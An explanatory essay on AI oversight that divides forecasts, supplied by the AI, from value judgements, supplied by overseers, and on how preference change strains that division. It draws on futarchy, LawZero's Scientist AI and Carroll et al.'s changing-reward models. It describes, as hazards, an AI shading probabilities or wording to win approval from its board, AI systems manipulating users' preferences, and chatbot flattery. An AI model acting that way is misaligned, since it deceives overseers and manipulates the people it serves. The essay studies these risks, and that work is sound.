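# Forecasts of changes in human preferences and the division between facts and values in AI oversight

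## Trusting an AI's forecasts while checking its value judgements

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deciding what it may do and stopping it where necessary. This gets harder as systems grow more capable, because overseers often cannot tell for themselves where a proposed action will lead. They can rely on the AI to predict what will happen and judge for themselves whether that would be good. This approach has a history in both economics and AI safety. It runs into difficulty when the action will change what people want, since people use their wants to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

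Suppose an AI working for a public health service proposes a chatbot companion for lonely adults, who would each talk to it for ten minutes every weekday. The AI forecasts that users will enjoy the conversations, though less as the weeks go by, that their loneliness will stay about the same, and that after a month they will want the company of AI more than they did at the start.

Evidence supports that forecast. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial very like it with 2,028 British adults. For four weeks, each participant talked to a version of the language model Llama-3.1-70B whose internal activations the researchers had altered to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. In the first session, users found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging by 11 points on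 a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left users 5.83 points keener to seek AI companionship in future than the relationship-avoiding versions did, with no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Among another 1,506 people, who had only one conversation, the researchers found no such shift a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. Anyone using the 5.83-point figure to forecast the effect of a new service would have to allow for the lack of a comparison with people who used no chatbot.

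A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an outcome is if someone takes a given action, for example "there is a 60% chance that users will want more AI company after a month". A *value judgement* ranks one outcome above another, or declares an outcome good enough to accept. A *preference* is anything a person wants or ranks higher, including moral and political values, so the term covers both a wish for company and a conviction that people ought to find company in one another. The *overseer* is the person or body that decides whether the AI may act, here the health service's board, and *authorisation* is the board's permission to act. Under the *fact–value division*, overseers rely on the AI's forecasts and check only its value judgements.

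The division fits in one line. Choose the action *a* with the highest value of

Σₒ P(o|a) · V(o)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the overseers allow action *a*, and V(o) is a number for how good that outcome is. The AI supplies P. The overseers supply V, or check a V that the AI has drafted.

In a simplified example, the AI forecasts two possible outcomes of launching the companion service. With probability 0.4, users gain confidence and see more of their friends, and their preferences don't change. With probability 0.6, they remain as lonely as before and come to crave AI company. The board scores the first outcome at +10, the second at −10, and not launching at 0. The expected value of launching is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, so the board refuses. It has used the AI's forecast without relying on the AI to judge whether the craving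 is bad.

### Why divide the work this way

People can score forecasts against what happened. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An event forecast at 60% that does occur scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and a forecaster who keeps the average low over hundreds of questions has shown some skill. The board's −10 can't be scored in this way, because no observation next spring will reveal that the right number was −4. Some forecasts can't be scored either, because P(o|a) is conditional on an action and the board only observes the results of the action it took. If a service never launches, for example, the board can't check the forecast of what would have happened if it had.

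Another reason to separate forecasts from value judgements is that the AI can predict consequences that its overseers cannot. A board would have little need of the AI if it could work out the consequences itself, and insisting on verifying every step would limit it to actions it already understood. The separation lets overseers use the AI's predictions and still reject a proposed action.

The remaining argument is about who has standing to decide, and it would hold even if the AI were an excellent judge of values. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article about AI in American government agencies, argues that trade-offs between values need democratic backing to be legitimate, and that no technical system can supply this backing, however capable it is. It calls the alternative "values laundering", in which a contestable choice passes for neutral computation. The article also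 allows, in some tension with this claim, that oversight would matter less if AI systems were truly aligned to the public good. For the companion service, the standing argument seems the stronger of the two, because the users will live with the result and a correct guess about what they would have chosen is still not their choice.

### Futarchy: voters define welfare, speculators predict it

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this division for whole governments. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2000) argues that democracies fail largely because they do not gather available information, so voters adopt policies that hurt most voters even though someone knew better. Speculative markets pay people to contribute what they know. Hanson therefore proposed "futarchy", in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement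 afterwards, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. In the short manifesto *Futarchy*, the basic rule is that a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would increase expected national welfare.

The estimate comes from two sets of trades in an asset that pays out in proportion to measured welfare. The organisers cancel the first set if the proposal does not become law and the second set if it does. The two prices then give expected welfare with the policy and without it. Representatives define V in the formula before trading begins, so speculators can estimate the entire sum, and each price is their estimate.

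Hanson has respectable evidence for trusting speculators. Betting markets came closer to the result than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on American presidential elections, and they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales 6 times out of 8. Election results and sales figures are known fairly soon and nobody disputes them, which may not be true of national welfare. Hanson also noted that nobody had directly compared market estimates with those of academic institutions.

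The scheme has weak points in both its values and its forecasts. Hanson accepts in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that legislators would make errors in defining welfare. The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* raises an objection about the forecasts: a decision market picks policies *correlated* with high welfare, but these policies may not cause it. If governments build stadiums mainly during booms, welfare given a new stadium will look high even if the stadium contributes nothing. So P(o|a) has to mean the probability of *o* if the overseers bring *a* about, which can be quite different from the probability of *o* after only learning that *a* occurred.

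### The Scientist AI: a predictor with no stake in the outcome

When Hanson's forecasters are accurate, it is because they have money at stake. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants an accurate forecaster with nothing at stake, because a forecaster that cares about the outcome could shade its forecasts. In the example, an AI that wanted the companion service to go ahead could get its way without having to argue with the board about values. It could swap the two probabilities, reporting 0.6 for the fuller social life and 0.4 for the craving, and the sum would rise from −2 to +2.

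*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), a non-technical overview, takes as its model a scientific theory, which describes what is without prescribing what ought to be. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) turns this idea into definitions and a formal safety argument. It centres on a Predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with the answer 0.05. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad starting set of hypotheses on a fixed body of data. Separate, auditable code determines how to use the answers.

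Two design choices are meant to keep preferences out of the Predictor. One is *contextualisation* of the training text. People write in order to persuade, flatter and plan, and a system that learns to continue their sentences may learn those purposes too. LawZero therefore wants to rewrite the data before training. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results are still stated as plain facts. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time, and the Predictor has to infer whether the source was right. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on that text would start to repeat it, whereas a Predictor trained on contextualised text would mostly learn about the people who write such things.

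Bengio and colleagues treat value statements the same way. "Red is the best color" is phrased like a fact, so they would record it as something a named person said, or as that person's preference. The Predictor can then learn what different people want, and forecast how their preferences will change, without adopting any of those preferences. LawZero says it can also predict that an action will breach a moral principle without caring about the principle.

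The other choice is *consequence-invariant training*, in which nothing may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens in the world once people use its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and is asked to predict Brazil's results. The player could predict a defeat and then throw the game. A forecaster rewarded for how events turn out has a similar incentive to influence them. The Predictor instead trains on a fixed dataset. Any later effects of its answers can enter the data for a future training run as ordinary observations, but they are never used to score the current run. The mathematical version of this condition concerns futures that share the same past and that the starting hypotheses treat as equally likely. If Q is a Predictor, σQ is the same Predictor after the labels of those futures are exchanged, and J is the training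 objective, then J(Q) must equal J(σQ). An objective that rewarded the Predictor when one of those futures came about would break this equality.

Human value judgements enter through the surrounding code, which decides whether to release an answer. The designers specify a harmful event H. The code asks the Predictor for the log-odds of H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it, and withholds the answer when the difference reaches a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a "normative decision" that humans should make, and they concede that a definition of harm able to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. In effect, this reduces V to a yes-or-no mark on each outcome, plus a threshold, which is too coarse for the companion service. One of their examples is a mental-health chatbot, with H defined as severe harm to some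 number of initially healthy users. Under that definition, the code would not block an answer for making a population crave AI company if nobody was severely harmed, unless the designers had included the craving in H.

The Scientist AI is so far a design. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. Their theorem bounds the chance that training yields a Predictor whose errors are coordinated in a way that causes harm, given assumptions about how rare such Predictors are and how little training favours them. It covers neither human misuse nor mistakes caused by limited data. If the assumptions hold, the theorem still contributes substantially to the fact–value division, because it gives overseers a reason to rely on P without re-deriving it.

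### The division of labour and the philosophical distinction

Philosophers have long argued over whether statements of fact and value differ in kind, and whether any description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. The fact–value division in AI oversight uses the same terms, but to assign jobs. That assignment can fail even if the philosophical distinction holds.

If the board members tried the companion themselves for a month before voting, the service they were supposed to judge might change their scores. This could happen without anyone deriving an *ought* from an *is*. Every sentence in their papers would still either describe a fact, such as "Users want more AI company", or express a value, such as "that is a loss".

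Conversely, someone who thinks moral claims are matters of fact might still object to an AI deciding them, because they believe that nobody can score the answers or that citizens are entitled to settle them. Bengio and colleagues take no position on whether moral claims are facts, and they do not guarantee that the Predictor would converge on the moral truth if there is one. Under any theory of ethics, though, it is a fact that someone said "torture is wrong".

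### Three conditions

The division works only under three conditions, whatever one's view of facts and values, and a change in preferences makes each condition harder to meet.

1. The standard V must not depend on the action. V may take changing wants into account, as the board did when it looked at a forecast of craving and wrote down −10. The trouble starts when the scores come from people whose wants the action has altered. Suppose users who had reached the craving outcome would score it at +5. With the same probabilities the sum becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = +7, and refusal turns into approval although no forecast was wrong. There is then no single V in the formula, only a V for each action. Futarchy faces the same danger, which Hanson meets in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* by barring policies that would substantially influence how welfare is defined or measured.

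2. The AI must be able to word the forecast without evaluating what it describes. "Loneliness scores will not change" comes close. "Users will become dependent" does not, and reports of preference change tend to drift towards words of that kind. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and classed this as a sign of dependency forming. They also point out that in healthy human relationships excitement fades while attachment deepens. What worried them was that users felt less understood as the weeks passed. That is a sensible reading, but a board that relied on the word "dependency" would have accepted a judgement along with the forecast. It could ask for the bare measurements instead, and somebody would still have to choose which measurements to report.

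3. Making the forecast must not alter the outcome. A weather forecast leaves the rain where it was. A forecast that most users will come to want AI company may reach those users, and it could reassure some who were hesitating or put others off. The probability the board needs is then P(o|a, f), where *f* is the forecast that the AI releases, and whoever chooses *f* has some hand in choosing *o*. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by treating each released prediction as an intervention in the world. Wants are more exposed to the problem than rainfall is, because people form them partly by looking at what other people want.

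## Choosing whose preferences judge a change in preferences

For the companion service, the forecast stayed the same, but refusal changed to approval when users who already had the craving did the scoring. This difficulty is general, and the argument for that claim has four premises.

1. An action will change what people want.
2. Their old and new preferences rank the available actions differently.
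3. A perfect forecast contains both rankings, along with the chance that people will come to hold the new preferences.
4. Nothing in the forecast determines which ranking should decide.

So the overseers have to make a value judgement that the forecast cannot supply, about whose preferences count.

Because of premise 2, the argument doesn't cover every change in preferences. Suppose a tutor makes a child fonder of reading, and the child would prefer the lessons to no lessons both before and after having them. The overseers then get the same answer whichever set of preferences they use. Premise 3 favors the AI, because real forecasts of what people will want are far from perfect. Premise 4 is the most open to dispute, and a formal model helps to show why.

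### A model in which preferences change

Researchers who train AI systems by reward usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that restriction. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is the tuple

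M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S is the set of states of the outside world and A the set of actions open to the AI. Each θ in Θ is a "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the step from *s* to *s′* by action *a*. The transition function

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

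is the probability that the world moves to *s′* and the person to θ′ if the AI takes action *a*. T is a forecast that includes changes in preferences. Applied over several steps, it yields the probability of every possible trajectory, meaning a complete record of states, preferences and actions. To choose a policy (a rule for what the AI does in each situation), somebody must also supply a function U that gives each trajectory a value. T and U do the work that P and V did for the board.

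In an ordinary MDP, U is the sum of the rewards. A DR-MDP has several reward functions, which may conflict. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy achieves the highest expected sum of R_θ for every θ that the person could reach. They assume that T and all the reward functions are known. Developers would have to learn them in practice, but the assumption strengthens the result, because the ambiguity remains even with complete knowledge.

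In the simplest example, an AI system can, at each step, expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he reverts if the AI stops. Each exposure scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his altered ones, whether or not he is a conspiracy theorist at the time, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

Let rₜ(θ) be the score of step *t* under preferences θ, and let doing nothing score 0 under either set of preferences. Below are the results of applying five possible standards to three steps.

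| Standard | Value of a trajectory | Expose Bob three times | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Σₜ rₜ(θ₀) | −300 | 0 |
| Preferences held at each moment | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Final preferences | Σₜ rₜ(θ_final) | +300 | 0 |
| Privileged preferences | Σₜ rₜ(θ_ideal) | −300 or +300, depending on θ_ideal | 0 |
| Unanimity | Σₜ rₜ(θ) at least as high as for doing nothing, for every θ | Fails, since −300 is below 0 | Passes |

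The zeros are a simplification. In a parallel example, Carroll and colleagues score inaction at +10 by the original preferences and −100 by the altered ones. Those values would not change any verdict in the table.

### Whether a fuller forecast could settle the matter

Carroll and colleagues argue that a modeller who treats preferences as facts about the world like any others, by putting θ into the state and using one reward function that depends on it, either hides the choice of standard or leaves it open. If the reward for each step comes from the preferences held at that step, the modeller has adopted the second standard in the table, perhaps without noticing. The enlarged state doesn't require this, because preferences may change during a step and the modeller could as easily have used the later ones. If the modeller doesn't say how the reward depends on θ, what to maximise is still undefined.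 Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has chosen U, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP, whatever the choice, as long as the state includes the full history.

They also argue more directly for premise 4. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want the nudges. Once energised, she wants them, even on future occasions when she will be tired and won't want them. The states, transitions and scores have the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Yet many people who side with the original Bob will be tempted to side with the energised Diana, though Carroll and colleagues allow that overriding the tired Diana may be paternalistic. A rule that depends only on that structure must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot support both views.

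One could object that the structure leaves out everything that matters, such as the facts that conspiracy theories tend to be false and exercise tends to be healthy. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on such omissions. A fuller forecast could include these facts, but the overseers would still need a principle connecting them to the decision, such as "disregard preferences that came from believing falsehoods". That principle is a value judgement, even if hardly anyone would reject it. Premise 4 doesn't imply that the judgement is difficult, and in Bob's case it seems easy.

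A forecast could also include which of their preferences people want to govern their lives. This helps when that higher-order preference stays the same through the change, as with a smoker who consistently wants to be rid of the craving. It doesn't help with Bob, because each version of him wants his own preferences to govern both versions.

Part of the fact–value division survives this argument. Overseers were always meant to supply the values, and they can write down "use the preferences people hold today" as easily as −10. But they now have to decide whose judgement of the outcome to use before the outcome is judged, and it is easy to make that decision by accident. Carroll and colleagues show that developers do roughly this when they train AI systems in several common ways.

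### Initial preferences

Judging everything by the preferences people start with seems cautious, and it gives the answer most people would want for the original Bob. It also appears to remove any reason for an AI to tamper with people's preferences, since changing them would no longer affect how outcomes are judged. Developers come close to this standard when they first learn a model of what someone wants and then train a system to pursue it.

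Starting preferences can cause trouble when they are bad, or merely early. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the best policy by his starting preferences is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. If he happened to return to his former outlook, the AI would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months might not undo it, because he will tend to repeat the same answer if the AI has kept him in one frame of mind.

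Even minor preferences can be locked in. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player initially cares only about the score and delivering finished soups. In this version of the game, people come to enjoy whatever they do, so putting a single onion in a pot would make the player like handling onions as much as delivering soups. A robot partner that maximises the player's initial preferences therefore has reason to block the player's way to the onions, even when using one would raise the score.

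Holding the standard fixed does not stop the AI from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will hate it and score each further step at −10. By his initial preferences, the best policy is to get him writing and keep encouraging him indefinitely. The AI therefore moves him away from the preferences it serves, because becoming a poet makes him stop wanting to be one. This standard also sets no limit on how unhappy he could be, since the total by his initial preferences would stay the same if the −10 became −1,000.

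Some people nevertheless ask for this standard. The best-known case is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes and criticises it. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me", and asks her to think that he has ceased to exist if he loses them. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses because she thinks the man who could release her from the promise no longer exists.

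Parfit approves of her refusal because of his earlier theory of what makes someone the same person over time. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) holds that identity consists of connections, such as memory and character, that come in degrees. When the connections between a man at twenty-five and at forty-five are weak enough, one can speak of an earlier and a later self, and the earlier self's commitments may bind the later one less.

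Beck mainly objects that this theory undermines the example it is meant to support. Parfit holds that nobody can bind another person by a promise, and that the same is true of selves. But if the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man has given away someone else's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife has had just as long to change, so she may no longer be the self who promised. And although the husband has lost his socialism, he has kept some of his memories and projects, which should leave him some right to release her.

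The objection seems sound, and it also counts against using initial preferences in other cases. The more an action will change people, the stranger it is to let their earlier preferences decide how they will live afterward. The Russian at least chose to bind his later self, but an AI that applied the same standard to everyone would hold most people to their earlier preferences without their agreement.

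### Preferences held at each moment

If earlier selves have no special claim on later years, perhaps the self living through each moment should judge it. Under this standard, the AI rightly leaves the poet alone, because a long run of −10s makes a writing career worse overall. Developers apply roughly the same standard when they train recommender systems to maximise engagement over time, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

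With Bob the result is worse. The first exposure costs 100 points and each later one earns 100, so by the third step it has paid to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this, their Theorem 1. It covers deterministic worlds with finitely many states and two sets of preferences, in which one action triggers the change of preferences and nothing reverses it. Let r̄ be the average score per step over an unlimited future, with each step judged by the preferences held at the time. Suppose that

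r̄(best policy after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes it) > ε

for some fixed margin ε above zero. Then, if the AI plans over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy brings about the change. The reason is that the cost of getting there is a fixed sum, whereas the advantage keeps accumulating. If changing people costs 1,000 points and then brings in one extra point per step, the change has paid for itself after 1,000 steps.

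The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he reverts when the exposure stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The condition concerns only how highly people score their lives after the change, so it would hold equally for new preferences that were wiser and for ones that were merely easier to satisfy. A long horizon does not favour every kind of influence. In another of the paper's examples, influence scores −10 in each of the first two steps, 9 in the third, 8 in the fourth, and one point less in each later step, while doing nothing scores 1 in every step. Influence is then optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

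Another example from Carroll and colleagues makes it hard to defend the standard by saying that the AI has done people good if they really are more satisfied afterwards. Under a person's first set of preferences, inaction scores 5 and influence scores 0. Under the second set, which influence produces and inaction undoes, inaction scores 25 and influence scores 20. Inaction is therefore 5 points better under both sets. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI gets the highest total by acting against both sets of preferences, simply because everything scores higher under the second. Adding up scores from different selves assumes a common scale, and it isn't clear what could establish one.

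Carroll and colleagues argue that having Bob score his own conversion far below −100 would not settle the conflict, even if that score better reflected his dread. If the original Bob may lower his score to outvote the conspiracy theorist, the theorist may raise his in return, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

### Final preferences

People often understand an experience better once it is over. A student may resent a demanding course in October but value it by June, and it would be odd to prefer the earlier opinion. Judging the whole trajectory by people's final preferences gives weight to this hindsight. The usual method of training chatbots on human feedback is similar, since reviewers compare responses after reading them.

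Of the standards in the table, this one restricts an AI the least. Bob's initial −100 no longer counts, because by the end he doesn't hold that opinion, and converting him is optimal even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think that some of the flattery and deception in chatbots has a similar origin, because the response that wins the comparison may be the one that influenced the reviewer.

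In the poet's case, the best policy by his final preferences is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. His old ambition then returns, and he looks back with approval on the years he hated. An AI that optimises for a person's preferences at one moment therefore has reason to influence what those preferences will be.

People often apply an everyday form of this standard when they choose something because they expect to be glad of it afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) identifies a principle that might justify this habit, which she calls Reflection for Desires, and argues that it is false. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect to prefer it in future, if that future preference will itself be reasonable, and if you won't then be in a worse position to know or to evaluate.

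Harman's clearest counterexample is a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to conceive a child. The girl knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman considers that later gladness entirely reasonable, since a mother need not wish her child out of existence just because waiting would have gone better. But the girl should still wait, because her future preference rests on a love she doesn't yet have and so gives her no reason now. Harman's other main case, of parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, has the same structure. She thinks the parents should prefer the implant and grants that this is controversial, but her counterexample needs only the weaker claim that they are not obliged to prefer that the baby go without it.

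This is more troubling for overseers than a case like Bob's, where they can dismiss the later approval as the product of bad information, because the mother isn't deceived or confused. Even if overseers confirm that the people affected will give well-informed and reasonable approval, the action could still be a mistake.

Harman also tests the idea of choosing whichever option will leave a person *more* glad, which is how the final-preference standard ranks +300 above 0. Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. Choosing by the strength of her gladness would still favor having the child, the worse choice, because she will love it and be intensely glad she had it. If she doesn't have the child, she will be only mildly glad, because prudence stirs weaker feelings than love.

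Harman accepts the reasoning in some cases. Someone who stays in to finish a paper will be glad of it tomorrow because finishing was the better choice, so the predicted gladness is good evidence that they should stay in. Predicted gladness is not good evidence when it would be unreasonable or based on misleading information, or when it would come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

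The main objection, which Harman credits to Philip Pettit, is that her cases all concern love, so the principle might still hold everywhere else. She replies that once the general principle has failed, nobody has any reason to believe a restricted version. That reply is a little hasty, because a rule with one well-understood exception can still be useful. An overseer might reasonably go on trusting predicted approval of a new bus timetable, for example. Predicted approval of the companion service is harder to trust, because users who come to want AI company may well approve of the service because they have grown attached to it. An overseer who accepts Harman's account would have to discount approval that comes from attachment, whether or not a chatbot counts as "someone".

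### Privileged preferences

The standards so far choose which preferences to use according to when the person holds them. Overseers could instead name one set of preferences, θ_ideal, as the right one and judge every trajectory by it. If they choose the original Bob's preferences and, should they think nudging Diana is justified, the energised Diana's, they get the answer they want in both cases. Carroll and colleagues have no objection to this as long as the chosen preferences lead to good behaviour, but they question whether anyone can choose well in more complicated settings. For instance, a social media feed will influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics whatever it shows them, so someone would have to decide which preferences are right in all of these areas.

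A more ambitious version relies on preferences that nobody holds. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) appeals to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. A related idea in philosophy is the ideal observer, whose reactions would settle moral questions. Roderick Firth required this observer to be omniscient.

Such proposals would have an AI predict what Bob would want under ideal conditions. Nobody could ever score this prediction against an outcome, because the conditions never occur. The board would still rely on it as it relies on other predictions, so the value judgement can look like one more forecast. The AI would have to infer the ideal preferences from real people's choices, which requires a theory of how those people make mistakes. The most common theory supposes that people choose better options more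 often than worse ones, with random errors. Carroll and colleagues call this theory clearly wrong, and they cite proofs that no method can in general recover both a person's biases and preferences from behaviour alone.

The poet is a counterexample here too. If the overseers privilege his ambition, the AI will push him into a life that destroys that ambition. θ_ideal could be the ambitious man, the unhappy one, or the man he would be after a year of calm reflection. Choosing among them requires a judgement that, by premise 4, cannot come from the forecast.

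### A weighted average of past, present and future selves

Rather than appoint one judge, overseers could give every self a share of the vote. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, develops this idea for individuals facing decisions such as whether to adopt a child or move abroad. He proposes that in such cases Pettigrew should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The value of an outcome *o* is then

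V(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Uᵢ(o)

where Uᵢ is the utility function of self *i*, meaning the scores that self gives to outcomes, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. For the probabilities, Pettigrew uses only the beliefs that the person holds now. This fits the fact–value division rather well, since it keeps one forecast and confines the disagreement to values.

In the three steps with Bob, one self holds the original preferences and two hold the altered ones. Equal weights give (−300 + 300 + 300)/3 = +100, so the AI should convert him. If the original Bob has a weight of 0.6 and the two later selves share the other 0.4, the result is 0.6 × (−300) + 0.4 × 300 = −60, so the AI should leave him alone.

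The main objection is that the result depends on the weights, which averaging doesn't supply. Pettigrew knows this, and according to a University of Bristol project description, the largest part of his book is about how to assign them. Equal weights aren't a safe default, because the action determines how many selves hold each view, and an AI could give the new view more weight by converting Bob early. Averaging also requires a common scale for the scores. If the conspiracy theorist's scores were twice as large, the −60 would become 0.6 × (−300) + 0.4 × 600 = +60, even though neither Bob had changed his mind.

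Pettigrew answers a more technical objection, that the result can depend on how finely one divides the possible outcomes. He proposes describing each outcome in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. That may be feasible for one person choosing a career, but a forecast that detailed for a health service with many users would be very long.

Even so, the average has one clear advantage over final preferences, which is that it also counts the preferences people had before the change. In a later paper on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, Pettigrew discusses a worry raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Such a nudge can still score poorly on an average that includes their earlier values, even if everyone now likes it.

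### Unanimous improvement

The remaining standard avoids both weights and a common scale by requiring agreement. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every set of preferences the person could reach rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π by preferences θ. Doing nothing always passes this test, so they add a second requirement, Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that cannot be improved for some θ without making it worse for another. They call the combination ParetoUD.

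ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The Taylor who would become a cook and the Taylor who would become a teacher disagree about which career is best, but they and the undecided Taylor all prefer either career to staying stuck. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage a change that a ban on all influence would forbid. But it doesn't determine which career the AI should encourage, which is the choice Taylor couldn't make.

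In the cases of Bob, Diana and the poet, the only policy that meets the standard is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the standard is often too conservative, and suggest that when no useful action meets it, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. They compared eight standards, including three that rely on a no-AI baseline or on short-horizon training, and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious.

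The unanimity test covers every set of preferences that some policy could produce, including ones that only manipulation would produce, and any of them can block a policy. Suppose the AI could also show Bob science documentaries, which he would score at +20 but would score at −20 if he became a conspiracy theorist. The documentaries would fail the test because of that −20, even though Bob would become a conspiracy theorist only if the AI made him one. Overseers could exclude such preferences, but they would then have to decide which preferences count, and unanimity was appealing because it avoided that decision.

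Requiring unanimity also doesn't guarantee that people avoid changes they now consider bad. In the companion service example, users who crave AI company might score the craving at +5, a fuller social life at +10 and no service at 0. At the original odds the service fails the test, because it is worth −2 by today's preferences. If a redesign cut the chance of the craving from 0.6 to 0.4, the service would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2 by today's preferences and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = +8 by the altered ones. It would then pass, despite a 40% chance of producing an outcome that today's users score at −10.

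## Describing a preference change as learning, growth or manipulation

The board scored the outcome in which users "come to crave AI company" at −10. "Crave" is a loaded word, and the board might have chosen −3 if the AI had written "come to enjoy". Whichever preferences the overseers use, they judge an outcome as someone has described it. An AI could therefore change the decision by changing its wording, without changing any probability.

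Take a predicted rise of about six points in users' wish for AI company, roughly the effect that Kirk and colleagues measured. The AI could report it in at least three ways:

- "Users will want AI company more."
- "Users will learn that they like AI company."
- "Users will be manipulated into wanting AI company."

"Want more" is the closest to a plain measurement, although someone still has to choose the measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. "Learn that they like" adds a factual claim, that users do like the company, and some approval, since people can only learn what is true. The factual claim would be false for the 23% of Kirk's participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less. "Manipulated" adds a claim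 about how the preference changed and criticism of whoever changed it.

The bare wording fits the fact–value division best, but it leaves out why users will want AI company more, which is what the board most needs to know.

### Kinds of preference change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways preferences change: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition. It also says AI assistants should avoid manipulating people's values. The table gives a rough definition of each kind of change, what a forecast could cover, and what it would leave to the overseers.

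| Kind | What happens | What a forecast could cover | What the overseers would still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | People find out something about the world or about what they enjoy | Which beliefs will change, and whether the new ones are true | Whether someone selected the information fairly |
| Reflection | People think harder about what they value | How long they will deliberate, and what reasons they will give | Whether the reasons are good |
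| Volition | People set out to change, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it | Whether they decided on the change beforehand | Whether they decided freely enough |
| Adaptation | People come to want what is available to them | Which options they will have, and how closely their wants will follow | Whether the options were unfairly narrow |
| Drift | Wants shift without a reason or a decision | That none of the other explanations fits | Whether the shift matters |
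| Manipulation | Somebody changes people's wants by improper means | Who will do what, and how much people will know about it | Whether the means are improper |

Facts are more useful for deciding whether a preference change is learning than whether it is growth or manipulation. Suppose users believe that chatbots forget every conversation, and the companion shows them otherwise. The AI could forecast what would happen if a similar group only read about the companion's memory in a leaflet from the health service. If the leaflet would produce the same six-point rise, users have learned something. This test works less well for people's own tastes. A leaflet can't convey what the conversations are like, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show whether someone has discovered a taste they already had or acquired a new one.

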